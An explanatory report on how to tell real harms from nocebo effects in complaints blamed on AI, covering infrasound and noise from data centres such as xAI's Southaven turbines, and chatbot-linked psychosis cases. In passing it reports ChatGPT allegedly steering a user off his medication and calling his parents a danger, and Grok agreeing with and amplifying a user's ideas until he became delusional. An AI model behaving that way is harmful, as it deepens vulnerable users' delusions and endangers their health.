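# Telling real harms from nocebo effects in community complaints about AI systems

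## What are people reporting, and what is a nocebo effect?

Two main groups of people blame AI systems for illness. Neighbours of data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI models, report headaches, nausea and broken sleep. They blame an audible hum or infrasound, which is sound below about 20 hertz that people hear or feel only when it is very strong. Chatbot users and their relatives report delusions, dependence and despair, and blame the conversations.

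Jason Haley lives in Southaven, Mississippi, within sight of a data-centre campus that the AI company xAI powers with dozens of gas turbines. In August 2026 he told the Tennessee public radio newsroom WPLN News that he was short of sleep, often felt a "pressure", and had ringing in his ears. He did not know whether his body was reacting to the noise or he had developed tinnitus.

In March 2025 a mother in Utah wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, about her son, who was having a delusional breakdown. She said ChatGPT was steering him away from his prescribed medication and describing his parents as a danger to him. Her complaint appears in Gizmodo's *This Was Trauma by Simulation*, a collection the news site obtained through a freedom-of-information request. The agency had blacked out identifying details, so Gizmodo could not verify the complaint.

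Neither complaint establishes what caused the problem, and Haley says so about the ringing. The mother feared that ChatGPT was making her son's delusions worse, which is a narrower claim than saying it started them. Other families make a stronger claim. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law, a litigation group, announced three new lawsuits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. One alleges that the chatbot led a healthy 15-year-old to suicide, and the other two allege that it induced psychosis.

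### The nocebo effect

A nocebo effect is a symptom that a person really feels but that comes from expecting harm, not from the thing they blame. The word is Latin for "I shall harm" and is the counterpart of "placebo". *The Link between Health Complaints and Wind Turbines* (Crichton, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) describes how the effect could work in an earlier dispute. People living near wind farms blamed infrasound for much the same symptoms that data-centre neighbours now report. Someone who hears that turbines cause headaches and dizziness starts checking for them without meaning to. Healthy people often have minor aches and dizzy moments, and a person on the lookout notices the ones that fit. Worry then causes more symptoms, such as a dry mouth, a racing heart and a bad night, which the person takes as further signs of the illness.

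The symptoms in this sequence, such as the racing heart, are real, and nobody is lying about them. Crichton and colleagues describe a study in ten German villages where researchers monitored residents' sleep for 12 nights while an experimental mobile-phone base station gave out either real or sham signals. The real signals had no detectable short-term effect on sleep, but residents who worried about base stations slept worse, by both their own reports and objective measurements. The study does not prove that worry caused the poor sleep, because the researchers could not assign worry at random and bad sleepers may simply be more inclined to worry. It does show that people can have measurable sleep loss even when they are wrong about its cause.

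Calling a symptom a nocebo effect is therefore a claim about its cause. The person still has the headache and still needs help with it, and an investigator has to work out what caused it.

### Six rival explanations

At least six explanations could account for complaints like Haley's or the Utah mother's:

- Direct harm from the accused exposure. Infrasound acts on the body, or a chatbot's replies build up a delusion, and the person would have stayed well without it.
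- Harm from something else at the same source. Turbines also make noise that people can hear and that wakes them, and a long fight with the operator wears them down. A chatbot user may lose whole nights of sleep to the conversation, whatever the replies contain.
- A nocebo effect. The person has heard that the hum or the chatbot makes people ill, and the expectation brings on the symptom.
- Misattribution. An ordinary illness such as migraine causes the symptom, and the person blames the data centre or the chatbot for it.
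- Reverse causation. The illness comes first and leads to the exposure, as when someone who is becoming psychotic starts talking to a chatbot all night.
- Coincidence. The exposure and the illness arrive together by chance.

Investigators can easily confuse a nocebo effect with misattribution because both involve a mistaken belief. In a nocebo effect, the belief produces the symptom, so the symptom should ease when the fear does. In misattribution, the symptom has another cause, so a migraine wrongly blamed on a data centre will continue even if the fear eases. Crichton and colleagues cite a Canadian analysis in which people near wind turbines reported symptoms about as often as the general population, which points to people blaming the turbines for symptoms they would have had anyway. That is decent evidence against a large effect on everyone, but an average could hide real harm to a few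 susceptible people.

Public arguments most often overlook the possibility that something else at the same source is causing the harm. At Southaven, the turbine plant's noise could explain a bad night without any infrasound. Scientific American reports an acoustics firm's estimate that low-frequency noise from the plant could be four to 16 times as loud as the usual background in a quiet suburb, depending on distance. Mathias Basner, a sleep researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told WPLN News that when he plays noise to sleeping volunteers in a laboratory, they wake briefly, their blood pressure and heart rate rise, and in the morning they do not remember waking. Expectation can't easily explain these reactions, since the volunteers were asleep when the noise came.

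Haley told local officials that he heard the noise constantly inside his house and was angry that it was still going on. Mississippi Free Press reports that officials later told him and his neighbours that neither the police nor code enforcement had the authority to act. Haley also says that the company promised an improvement within a week and did not deliver it. This kind of stress can also disrupt sleep, so even if infrasound at Southaven were shown to be harmless, the turbines and the company could still be responsible for harm to residents.

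Reverse causation hardly arises for data centres, since residents' symptoms don't cause xAI to install turbines (although a person who already sleeps badly may notice a hum that others sleep through). For chatbots, it is a serious alternative explanation. In López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, gives the example of a patient who takes a lot of showers when he is becoming manic. The showers are a symptom of the mania and do not cause it, and heavy chatbot use might also be a symptom. Sarma's account leaves two other possibilities open. Chatbot use might trigger psychosis in someone who would never otherwise have had it, or it might make an illness that was already developing start sooner or become more severe. The Utah complaint reads most naturally as a claim that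 ChatGPT aggravated an existing illness.

Several of these explanations can apply to the same person. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes Jim, a 51-year-old sign-maker from the west of England. He started using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to find ways to earn money at home, and within days he was talking to it for hours at a time. Grok agreed with whatever he proposed and added to it. He stopped sleeping and came to believe that the chatbot was alive, and in April 2025 he entered a psychiatric facility under the Mental Health Act. He had been diagnosed with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder and had a history of drug use, but he had never been psychotic before.

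Jim's doctors now believe that his extended chatbot use brought on the episode. If they are right, the exposure harmed him directly. The sleeplessness probably contributed too, and his history may have left him more vulnerable than most users. As he got worse, his family encouraged him to sit at his laptop because nothing else kept him still, so there was also some reverse causation, with the illness increasing the exposure. A nocebo effect is a poor explanation here. Jim came across a news story about other people's delusions only after he had recovered, so the story cannot have made him ill, though it may well have strengthened his belief about why he fell ill. An investigator who insisted on a single cause for Jim would leave out part of what happened.

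### How to tell them apart

The tools for separating these explanations come from epidemiology, the study of how illness spreads through populations, and the ideas are simple.

An exposure is the thing people blame, described precisely enough to measure. "Living near a data centre" is too vague, because people beside the Southaven turbines live with audible noise, exhaust fumes, a dispute with the operator and possibly infrasound, all at once. "Using ChatGPT" is also too vague unless someone records which model the person used, for how many hours, at what time of night, and what the replies contained.

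The base rate is how often a condition occurs in a population regardless of the suspected cause. Headache, insomnia and tinnitus are so common that any street with a new data centre will include people with each of them. Psychosis is much rarer, but ChatGPT has over 900 million weekly users, according to an OpenAI figure cited in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 10,000 has a first psychotic episode each year. About 90,000 ChatGPT users would then have one each year, or roughly 1,700 a week, even if the product were harmless, and some would be in the middle of a long conversation with it at the time.

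Numbers like that make individual stories hard to interpret. The Human Line Project, a Canadian group that gathers accounts of delusional spirals involving chatbots, had collected almost 450 by June 2026. That total doesn't show that chatbots cause psychosis, nor does it rule that out, because nobody knows what share of cases reaches the group. It would help to compare the rate of psychosis among heavy users with the rate among similar people who use chatbots little or not at all.

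"Similar" matters because of confounders, which are third factors that affect both the exposure and the illness and so make them look connected. Prescribed stimulants are one example. López González lists them, along with lost sleep, among the risk factors of one patient whose delusions appeared during heavy chatbot use. A stimulant can keep someone awake and using a chatbot all night, and it can also contribute to psychosis. Stimulant users might then have higher rates of both chatbot use and psychosis than other people, even if the chatbot had no effect on them. The usual remedy is to compare people who are alike in the confounder, such as heavy and light chatbot users who all take the same drug.

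Researchers use blinding and sham exposure to control for expectation. If a friend says she can taste the difference between tap water and bottled water, a fair test is to pour both into identical cups without telling her which is which. This is blinding, and it works better if the person handing her the cups does not know either, since a glance or a tone of voice can give the answer away. In a sham exposure, participants believe they may be exposed to something when they are not. For example, they may be told that a loudspeaker in the room could be playing infrasound when it is silent. If 30 people in 100 get a headache whether the speaker is silent or playing, the sound has not added to the number of headaches, even though those people do have headaches.

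Sham exposures sometimes happen by accident. Crichton and colleagues mention residents who complained of symptoms from a mobile-phone tower that was not yet active. Radiation from the tower cannot have caused those symptoms. We cannot tell from this episode whether expectation produced them or whether the residents blamed the new tower for ordinary ailments. We also cannot tell what effects an active tower would have.

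### Two ways to be wrong

An investigator can dismiss a harm that is real, or certify one that is not.

When an investigator dismisses a real harm, the people affected go on losing sleep or losing touch with reality, and they lose the trust of those who might have helped, while the company responsible saves the cost of a repair. Jim's family called paramedics and took him to doctors and several emergency departments, and each time staff sent him home. Microsoft responded better to complaints about a hum at its data centre in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. Its *Update on our investigation of humming sound at our Mount Pleasant datacenter* (2026) reports that engineers investigated the source and put noise controls in place, and that several neighbours confirmed the fix. If Microsoft had blamed those complaints on anxiety, the hum would have continued. Crichton and colleagues, who argue for the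 nocebo explanation of wind-farm complaints, treat it as a basic rule that investigators must first search thoroughly for a physical cause.

Certifying a false harm may force the operator to spend money on the wrong repair, but much of the damage falls on the people the warning was supposed to protect. Some of them will develop symptoms because of the warning. Others will stop looking for the real cause of their symptoms. Crichton and colleagues note that people have blamed wind farms for diabetes, skin cancer and stroke, all of which need prompt medical care. Similarly, a family that blames a son's first psychotic episode entirely on an app may take away the app and delay seeing a psychiatrist. A town that wins a limit on infrasound may still have the audible hum.

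People can correct one of these errors while committing the other. Joshi (2026), in *The exact wrong lesson to learn from data centre infrasound fears*, accuses both sides of the current argument over data centres of doing this. He thinks that loud warnings about infrasound risk causing the symptoms they describe, and that the debunkers are right on the science but let developers off for treating communities badly. Joshi used to work in the wind industry and is openly hostile to the AI companies, so he writes as a participant. In his experience in Australia, fear of wind-farm infrasound took hold where developers had already made people angry, and refuting the theory did little to reduce the anger.

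For a given amount of evidence, requiring stronger proof before acting reduces false alarms but misses more real harms. Basner objects to calls to run 15 more studies and decide in 20 years, which he regards as an easy way out for industry. The research he wants to apply now is mostly about audible noise from roads, railways and aircraft, so it gives good support for quieting a hum that people can hear but little for any claim about infrasound. Quieter turbines would probably help Haley sleep, whatever explains the "pressure". A public warning about infrasound is riskier, because it can make people ill if it is wrong.

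## What is the dispute over data-centre infrasound about?

The residents suing data-centre operators in Mississippi, Tennessee and Michigan complain of noise they can hear. The claim that inaudible sound is also making neighbours ill reached its largest audience through a 2026 video by Benn Jordan, a musician and popular YouTuber. Andy Masley, a blogger and former physics teacher, replied that harm from inaudible infrasound is "fake". Joshi, who had spent years on the same argument about wind farms, then criticised both.

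### The sites and the lawsuits

xAI's turbines in Southaven power its data centres across the state line in Memphis. The law firm Lieff Cabraser (2026), which represents people living nearby, says that xAI went from three turbines to 18 between August and September 2025, after residents had already complained, and later to 69.

Haley is one of three Southaven residents who sued xAI, SpaceX and MZX Tech on 8 June 2026, Mississippi Free Press reports. They want to represent a class of more than 10,000 people, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk's xAI and SpaceX sued over disruptions from data center plant* (2026). They say the noise makes them lose sleep and gives them headaches and persistent ringing in the ears. They accept that xAI tried to reduce the noise, Memphis Flyer reports, but say the attempt failed.

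On 23 September 2026 residents of southern Memphis filed a second class action, this time in Tennessee. They describe squealing, roaring, rumbling and humming that comes through their walls, vibration they can feel, and dust and ash on their property. They want damages and an order barring xAI from operating unless it can do so without harming the neighbourhood. The law firm Lieff Cabraser makes no claim about infrasound in its announcement of the case.

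Both suits allege private nuisance, an unreasonable interference with someone's use of their home. Plaintiffs can win such a claim without proving that noise caused a disease, so a verdict against xAI would not establish what caused anyone's tinnitus.

The turbines also emit exhaust, and if fumes and noise reach the same houses, an investigator has to separate their effects. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, announced on 30 October 2026 that a court had refused to dismiss a separate lawsuit over air pollution from the turbines. The ruling lets that case go ahead without deciding who is right.

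In Dowagiac, Michigan, the complaint is about high-pitched noise rather than infrasound. Neighbours say the noise is constant and makes it hard to sleep or sit outdoors, according to WOWO's *Michigan Data Center Noise Complaints Grow* (2026). One resident compared it to a vacuum cleaner with a clogged filter running in the living room. The site opened as a cryptocurrency mine in 2021 and became an AI data centre in 2024, according to Leong's *Unbearable 24/7 Data Center Noise Sparks Lawsuit From Furious Residents* (2026). The city set limits of 65 decibels by day and 55 at night and fined the operator for exceeding them. As of July 2026, the parent company, Hyperscale Data, was contesting the fines, and homeowners had sued it.

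Residents have also sued over the hum from Microsoft's data centre at Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. They say the hum is hard to measure and lowers the value of their homes (Freedman, 2026, *Data center noise lawsuits test limits of local ordinances*).

The most alarming stories come from a bitcoin mine in Granbury, Texas, not an AI data centre. A company called MARA runs banks of computers there to earn cryptocurrency. Like AI computers, these machines need constant cooling, and neighbours compare the noise to a jet engine. Jordan interviewed some of the neighbours for his video, and Masley (2026) quotes the interviews in his reply.

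Cheryl Shadden, who lives across the road from the mine, told Jordan that she had motion sickness, nausea, ringing ears, anxiety and permanent hearing loss. She thought he was making a film about ordinary noise, because he had not told her about his interest in infrasound. Masley calls this dishonest, but it also means that Shadden was not fitting her list of symptoms to Jordan's theory, which makes her account more useful as evidence. She could still have expected the audible roar to make her ill.

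The video also describes a six-year-old girl who began having seizures in the summer of 2024. Her family took out a second mortgage and moved to another county, and the seizures reportedly stopped. Doctors call it a positive dechallenge when a symptom goes away after a suspected cause is removed, and it is a reason to take the mine seriously as a cause. But the family left everything about the place at once, including the roar, any infrasound, the broken nights and the stress of living there. Medication or age might also explain the recovery, since some children outgrow seizures.

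Masley points out that lost sleep can make seizures more likely, so audible noise could be enough to explain the girl's illness. That is plausible, but he also writes that audible sound is "clearly" the cause. The move cannot prove that either audible sound or infrasound made her ill.

### What they agree on

All three writers accept that the neighbours' symptoms are real and that audible noise harms people. Masley calls the noise at Granbury terrible and says he has become more worried about data-centre noise in general. Joshi thinks data-centre noise is worse than wind-farm noise, because wind developers usually have to build further from homes. The three disagree about whether sound that nobody can hear or feel adds to the harm.

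Jordan thinks infrasound must be involved, because many of the symptoms people report at Granbury do not look to him like effects of noise. He mentions vertigo, heart palpitations and pulmonary embolisms (blood clots in the lungs). Masley answers that these are exactly the symptoms you would expect from decades of research on loud noise.

That claim is too strong, at least for blood clots. It is also hard to reconcile with another of Masley's arguments, that a long list of unrelated complaints is typical of a nocebo effect, whereas real noise has specific effects such as hearing loss and heart disease. Shadden's list is also long and varied. If that counts against infrasound as the cause, it should count against audible noise too.

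A better answer to Jordan is that he would need to show that these conditions are more common near the mine than among similar people elsewhere.

### "Not yet proven" and "fake"

In *the altruists have arrived*, Jordan (2026) objects that there is "an infinite distance" between something not yet proven and something fake. He is right as a point of logic, but he had made a much stronger claim in the video. Masley quotes him as saying, "We know that infrasound can tangibly harm your health".

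Masley also makes a concession, admitting that harm from inaudible infrasound could "technically exist". He says he calls it fake because researchers have looked for it for half a century without finding it. Both men, when pressed, accept that the harm is possible and that nobody has conclusively shown it. They disagree about how much the failure to find it should count against it.

Jordan argues that the body can respond to sound without hearing it. He cites research on pressure-sensitive channels in cells and says that bones and organs have their own resonant frequencies. In *To be clear, I do understand how sound works*, Masley concedes that some cells in the inner ear, the outer hair cells, react to infrasound too weak for a person to notice. But he denies that this reaction makes anyone dizzy or sleepless, since properly blinded experiments have looked for such symptoms and not found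 them.

Masley has the stronger argument. Ears respond to whispers without harm, so a response in the ear is a reason to test for illness but not evidence of it. His conclusion still depends on how good the tests are, and an experiment lasting a few days can't rule out an effect that takes years, or one that affects only a few people.

Jordan also says that studies of wind turbines don't settle the matter for data centres. Data centres run day and night, use high-speed fans and sometimes large generators, and are often closer to homes. They were uncommon until recently, so he isn't surprised that there is little evidence against them. Masley replies that scientists don't need to repeat the research for every kind of machine.

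Masley is also right about this in principle, since the effect of a pressure wave on the body doesn't depend on whether it came from a turbine blade or a fan. The results should carry over if the frequency, strength and duration are similar, which has to be established by measurement. Jordan says he recorded infrasound far above the usual background at the Memphis and Granbury sites, but Masley doubts the readings.

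Masley suggests looking at the people who work inside data centres. He argues that if infrasound near these buildings made people ill, the staff should be worst affected, and they are easy to find. This is a good idea for a study, but healthy staff would not prove that neighbours are safe. Neighbours sleep beside the site instead of leaving after a shift, and workers who feel ill may quit before a researcher can count them.

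### Research on data centres themselves

Jordan says evidence about data centres is starting to arrive, and names two publications. One is a 2026 report by the Environmental and Energy Study Institute (EESI), a US non-profit. According to Jordan, it links vertigo, nausea and high blood pressure in Virginia and Texas to cooling equipment, and notes that ordinary sound meters miss low-frequency energy. Masley thinks the report is good but says it concerns audible low-frequency noise. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers face increasing complaints about inaudible but 'felt' infrasound* repeats EESI's figure for the worst cases, as much as 96 decibels around the clock. Noise that loud would keep people awake even without infrasound.

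The other publication, a review called *Health implications of the rapid rise of data centers in Virginia*, compares an official state estimate of data-centre noise, 40 to 59 decibels, with a federal guideline of 55 decibels for outdoor noise averaged over day and night. It also lists illnesses that other research has tied to long-term noise, including heart disease, high blood pressure, tinnitus and poor sleep. Masley found no mention of infrasound in it. The review supports concern about audible noise, particularly at the upper end of the estimated range. But applying general noise research to Virginia provides weaker evidence than examining the people who live beside the data centres.

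Anyone who does examine them will have to choose the comparison group carefully. Joshi quotes the biologist Sandra Steingraber's summary of an April 2026 report, which found that data centres cause health problems where they are built and that developers tend to build them where people already have many health problems. Because of the second finding, neighbours could be sicker than the national average even if a data centre had done them no harm. Researchers could reduce this problem by recording residents' health before a site opens and following similar towns that do not get one.

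### Jordan's sources and everyone's interests

Much of Masley's reply concerns the papers that Jordan shows on screen. One is a Finnish survey in which people near wind turbines blamed infrasound for their symptoms. The researchers behind the wider project that included this survey went on to reject that explanation, in a report called *Infrasound Does Not Explain Symptoms Related to Wind Turbines*. Another is a review of low-frequency noise, most of it audible, in which Jordan highlights a series of symptoms. Masley traced several of these, including dizziness, to a list of questions that researchers had asked residents near a wind farm, but the researchers reported that they had not observed dizziness.

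Jordan answers that his on-screen graphics "are not always citations" and do not always match what he is saying. This concedes a good deal, because viewers cannot tell which graphics are meant as evidence. Even Joshi, who dislikes most of what Masley writes about AI, found no errors in Masley's references and agrees that Jordan's referencing is sloppy. Joshi also thinks Jordan should have run his experiment on volunteers under much tighter control. Masley also accuses Jordan of deliberately misleading people, but errors in a video do not prove that, and Jordan says he checks his facts and often has lawyers read his scripts.

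Jordan in turn accuses Masley of attacking him for money. Masley has a grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, and Jordan claims its partners have an interest in data centres. Masley confirms the grant but says it came with no conditions. He says he received it only a month earlier, after writing on the subject unpaid for more than a year, and that the funder would probably prefer data centres to be built more slowly.

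Jordan also has a stake in the dispute. He funds his investigations through a non-profit, with income from his videos and viewers, and says he takes no salary from it. He is developing a portable infrasound sensor. Legislators cite his work when they vote on data centres, and he would lose some of that standing if infrasound were found to be harmless.

This is a reason to check both men's claims instead of trusting either man, but it doesn't show whether infrasound causes nausea. Anyone can check what a published paper found, while Jordan's interviews and recordings are much harder to check.

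### Why the idea catches on

Joshi accepts most of Masley's science but thinks it leaves out anger at developers, which he saw contribute to the same fear of infrasound in Australia. He argues that this anger turns into fear when someone arrives with a frightening explanation. He recalls a wind developer whose large project met no opposition because the neighbours shared in the profits. The developer told him that campaigners against wind farms went only where people were already angry and "looking for ammo". Joshi believes fair treatment prevents such fears better than debunking does.

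xAI's neighbours have plenty to be angry about, if their allegations are true. The Memphis plaintiffs say that the company put up tall black fences and posted guards in camouflage. In the Southaven suit, Memphis Flyer reports, residents say that MZX Tech gave $1.4 million to the police department they call when the noise is bad.

An investigation that Masley describes gives Joshi some support. In 2019 staff at a charity for homeless people felt ill during and after two episodes of loud noise and vibration from a neighbouring landfill. The staff felt that their employer and the county had handled the episodes badly, and investigators from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health concluded that the resulting distrust was affecting how they experienced their symptoms. The investigators measured sound levels that were not known to be harmful, but they did so four months after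 the episodes, during normal operation, and said they could not determine what had caused the illness.

Joshi has reasons to favour the nocebo explanation. He used to work in the wind industry, and he is a friend of Crichton and Chapman, who championed it. He also says he knows nothing about infrasound from data centres.

Another problem with his theory is that a developer who ignores the neighbours may also build close to their homes and save money on noise barriers. Such developers' sites would then be louder and draw more complaints, even if anger had no effect on anyone's health. To separate the effects of anger and noise, researchers would need to compare places where the noise is similar but the developers have treated people differently.

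## Could the measuring instrument miss the exposure?

Comparing sites with similar noise requires measuring the noise, and the usual sound meter measures low frequencies poorly. An official meter can show almost nothing even when strong infrasound is present. Residents who distrust a passing result may therefore be right about the meter, but they would need separate evidence that the sound it missed was making them ill.

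### Decibels and filters

Sound is a rapid variation in air pressure. Its level in decibels is 20 log₁₀(*p*/*p*₀), where *p* is the measured pressure and *p*₀ is a fixed reference of 20 micropascals, close to the faintest sound people can hear. A rise from 60 to 80 decibels therefore means ten times the pressure and a hundred times the power, although the decibel figure increases by only a third.

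People hear low notes less well than the pitches of speech, so most meters filter the sound before displaying a single number. A-weighting (dBA) reduces low frequencies heavily, to imitate hearing at moderate sound levels. C-weighting (dBC) reduces them much less, and Z-weighting (dBZ) doesn't filter the sound. G-weighting (dBG) is for infrasound. It follows the sensitivity of human hearing below 20 hertz and cuts off sharply above that, according to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Laboratory Evaluation of Annoyance of Low Frequency Noise*.

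NTi Audio's *Certified sound level meters offer noise measurements* lists the adjustments in IEC 61672, the international standard for sound meters. At 20 hertz, A-weighting subtracts 50.5 decibels and C-weighting subtracts 6.2. A steady 20-hertz tone at 80 decibels therefore reads 29.5 dBA, 73.8 dBC or 80 dBZ.

If a street already measures 50 dBA, adding this tone would raise the reading to 50.04. The tone alone would need a true level of 105.5 decibels to reach 55 dBA. Most local noise rules rely on dBA, according to *Is data center noise a health hazard?* by Quiet Communities, a US group that campaigns against noise. A data centre could therefore meet such a rule and still fill a bedroom with a low rumble.

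Subtracting the dBA reading from the dBC reading gives a quick check for low-frequency noise. *Should Limit Values Be Set for Infrasound Caused by Wind Turbines?* (Pawlaczyk-Łuszczyńska, Wszołek and colleagues, 2025) describes a German guideline that treats a gap of 20 decibels or more as a sign of such noise. The gap for the 20-hertz tone is 44 decibels. But a very quiet room can also have a large gap, so the check doesn't show whether the low-frequency sound is loud.

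### What people can hear

The level at which people can hear infrasound depends on its frequency. Watanabe and Møller (1990), in *Low Frequency Hearing Thresholds in Pressure Field and in Free Field*, tested 12 people in an airtight concrete chamber with 48 loudspeakers. On average, they could just hear a 20-hertz tone at 78.7 decibels and a 10-hertz tone at 97.2. The average threshold at 4 hertz was 107.1 decibels, which may be slightly too low because the test tones were short. Pawlaczyk-Łuszczyńska and colleagues give a threshold of 108 decibels at 5 hertz, based on pooled studies.

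The table combines these thresholds with NTi Audio's adjustments, for a tone whose true level is always 80 decibels.

| Frequency | dBA reading | dBC reading | Average hearing threshold (dB) | Tone compared with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 Hz | 53.8 | 79.2 | 35.9 | 44 dB above |
| 31.5 Hz | 40.6 | 77.0 | 61.1 | 19 dB above |
| 20 Hz | 29.5 | 73.8 | 78.7 | 1 dB above |
| 10 Hz | 9.6 | 65.7 | 97.2 | 17 dB below |

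For a resident, the 31.5-hertz tone is probably the most troubling case. The meter reads about 41 dBA, which looks harmless, but the rumble is far above most people's hearing threshold. A slight increase in level can also turn a barely audible low-frequency sound into a loud one, according to Møller and Pedersen (2004) in *Hearing at low and infrasonic frequencies*.

A dBA meter misses nearly all sound at 10 hertz, but so does the average ear, so a misleadingly low reading is no evidence of harm. As Møller and Pedersen point out, anyone who drives fast with a window open is exposed to infrasound strong enough to perceive. A dBA meter in the car would discount that infrasound just as heavily. *Data Center Noise and Infrasound*, a guide for residents from the US city of Linn Valley, calls the low reading a limitation of the method, "not proof of an undetectable hazard". Finding out whether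 infrasound below the hearing threshold affects people requires experiments on people, not a better meter.

Hearing thresholds also differ between people. In Watanabe and Møller's experiment, the standard deviation between listeners was mostly 4 to 6 decibels, so some people in a house would hear the 80-decibel tone at 20 hertz and others would not. *On the potential sources of a low-frequency sound percept* (Baumann, Voss and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about one person in a hundred can hear a 31.5-hertz tone at 43 decibels, which is under 4 dBA. An inspector who hears nothing in a bedroom therefore has not shown that the resident is imagining a hum.

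Some hums have no outside source. Baumann and colleagues tested 28 people who heard a low hum that people around them often did not. Most did not have unusually sensitive hearing, and 11 still heard the hum at the laboratory, which was outside most participants' home towns. The researchers suspect that the cause is often low-pitched tinnitus. They recruited through a social-media group, so the proportion may be quite different among data-centre neighbours. It is still worth asking residents who complain of a hum whether it stops when they sleep elsewhere.

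Some residents say they feel the sound rather than hear it. In an experiment described by Møller and Pedersen, ten hearing and ten deaf people felt vibration in the body at similar levels, about 20 to 25 decibels above the normal hearing threshold. Airborne infrasound strong enough to feel in the body should therefore be audible to most people. Audible infrasound can also cause a feeling of pressure at the eardrums. For this to explain the "pressure" that Haley reports in Southaven, the level in his house would have to be somewhere near 97 decibels at 10 hertz, which a suitable instrument would easily detect.

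Infrasound that nobody can hear could still keep someone awake by rattling a window. Pawlaczyk-Łuszczyńska and colleagues list Japanese criteria for investigating rattling windows and doors, and the criterion at 10 hertz is 73 decibels, about 24 decibels below the average hearing threshold. The harm would come from the audible rattle, and fixing the window might be enough to stop it, but an investigator who measured only dBA would not find the cause.

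### Microphones, wind and averages

Switching a meter to Z-weighting does not help if its microphone cannot pick up the sound. The IEC (2013), which publishes the standard, describes these meters as intended for sounds generally within the range of human hearing. Some cheap models are specified only down to 31.5 hertz. Below that, a meter may read low because of its microphone, even when the sound is strong.

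Wind causes the opposite error. Gusts passing over a microphone create pressure changes that look like low-frequency sound, so a breezy evening can produce high infrasound readings even with no source nearby. Investigators should use a windscreen, record wind speed, and discard data from windy periods.

Averages can hide the noise that wakes people. Suppose a bedroom is at 40 decibels all day and night except for ten minutes at 3 a.m., when a machine raises the level to 65. The 24-hour average is 45 decibels, which doesn't show the interruption, and a single reading at noon would miss it.

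The meter's location also matters. The Danish agency says investigators should measure low-frequency noise and infrasound inside homes, although they usually measure traffic and industrial noise outdoors. Walls block high frequencies better than low ones, so a low-frequency sound masked by traffic hiss outdoors may stand out indoors. The level can also vary within a room.

A reading taken beside a machine can overstate residents' exposure. Linn Valley's guide criticises the 96-decibel claim because levels inside equipment areas do not establish the level at a house. Such a figure is of little use without the distance, the weighting, the averaging period and a list of the machines running.

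Most communities also have no record from before construction. Jordan advises residents to start one now, using a small sensor that logs infrasound and ground vibration every day, because operators often answer complaints by saying nobody can prove the infrasound wasn't there already. Masley supports baseline recordings of audible noise but opposes monitoring infrasound, because he expects people to be frightened when they discover how much of it there is everywhere.

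Masley's worry is reasonable if residents collect raw numbers that nobody explains. But a baseline would also be the best way to show that a frightening level of infrasound was there before the data centre. It would protect an innocent operator as well as a resident with a real complaint.

### The Prince William County measurements

Even a good sound meter may be unable to distinguish one source of noise from another. In Prince William County, Virginia, residents of the Great Oaks neighbourhood had complained about a nearby data centre. For *Great Oaks Sound Monitoring*, the acoustics consultant Nelson (2025) placed two meters among the houses for about four and a half days in late April. He calculated sound levels for every ten minutes, checked audio recordings, and removed periods with wind, rain, mowing or long trains.

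He concluded that a single spot measurement, the format in the county's noise ordinance, could not separate the data centre's noise from traffic noise. As is typical of traffic, levels were high by day and low at night, and the sound peaked around 63 hertz, from engines, and around 1,000 hertz, from tyres.

An inspector who took a single spot reading at 4 a.m. might also have cited the data centre for noise from another source. A strong 90-hertz tone appeared early on weekday mornings, sometimes reaching the 60s or 70s in decibels and far exceeding the county's limits. Nelson had been told that it came from a commuter-rail yard.

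The C-weighted readings were more informative than the A-weighted ones. The two meters showed almost the same dBA level at any given moment, and it rose and fell with traffic. The dBC level was higher at one location and did not always follow the traffic, so Nelson inferred that the data centre was adding low-frequency noise. He subtracted one location's levels from the other's and estimated that the data centre raised the low-frequency bands by 2 to 4 decibels. This estimate assumes that traffic was equally loud at both locations, which he could not check directly.

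Nelson's *Bonneville Ln Sound Monitoring* (2025) describes overnight measurements he took in May at a house with no data centre or industrial site reported nearby. They showed the same two peaks and the same daily cycle, and the highest night-time dBC level of any location he compared. Neither a high dBC reading nor a low dBA reading is therefore enough to tell whether a data centre is the source of a noise.

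Nelson concluded that traffic dominated the sound at Great Oaks and that the data centre's noise was embedded in it. Residents may still have been able to hear the data centre. He also found a steady 55-hertz tone at every location and at all hours, averaging about 51 decibels outdoors. He estimated that a typical house would reduce it to about 39 decibels indoors, or 14 dBA, and thought it was likely to be audible and potentially annoying.

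"Likely" may be a little strong for an average listener. Interpolating between Watanabe and Møller's thresholds at 50 and 63 hertz suggests that the average person needs about 42 decibels to hear a 55-hertz tone, though perhaps a quarter of people would hear it at 39. That level also equals a Dutch indoor criterion for that frequency band, in the list from Pawlaczyk-Łuszczyńska and colleagues, and is 4 decibels below the British one. The tone is therefore borderline, but a reader couldn't tell that from the figure of 14 dBA. Since the indoor level is an estimate, someone should measure it in the bedrooms of the people who complained.

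### What Jordan's recordings can show

Jordan's video has a more basic problem, which is that his readings don't show how loud the sound actually was. At the xAI site he describes a low rumble at about −28 and infrasound "like 10 dB louder than that". Masley thinks these figures are relative to the loudest signal the recorder can capture, as levels in audio software normally are.

If so, the infrasound was at −18 on that scale, and its true level depends on the equipment and its settings. If the recorder's maximum corresponded to 130 decibels in the air, the infrasound was at 112 decibels, which most people can hear at 10 hertz. If the maximum corresponded to 90 decibels, the infrasound was at 72 decibels, which almost nobody can hear at that frequency. Jordan could have calibrated the scale by recording a tone of known strength with the same settings, if he also knew how the microphone responded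 to infrasound.

He also says infrasound at the Memphis and Granbury sites was so far above the usual background that it makes little sense to express the difference on a linear scale, "like 25,000% higher". That increase would make it 251 times the background, a rise of 48 decibels if he was comparing pressures, as Masley assumes, but only 24 if he was comparing power. Either figure is a ratio, so whether people could hear the infrasound also depends on the background level. A 48-decibel rise from a background of 30 decibels gives 78, which is inaudible at 10 hertz, while the same rise from 60 gives 108, which most people would hear.

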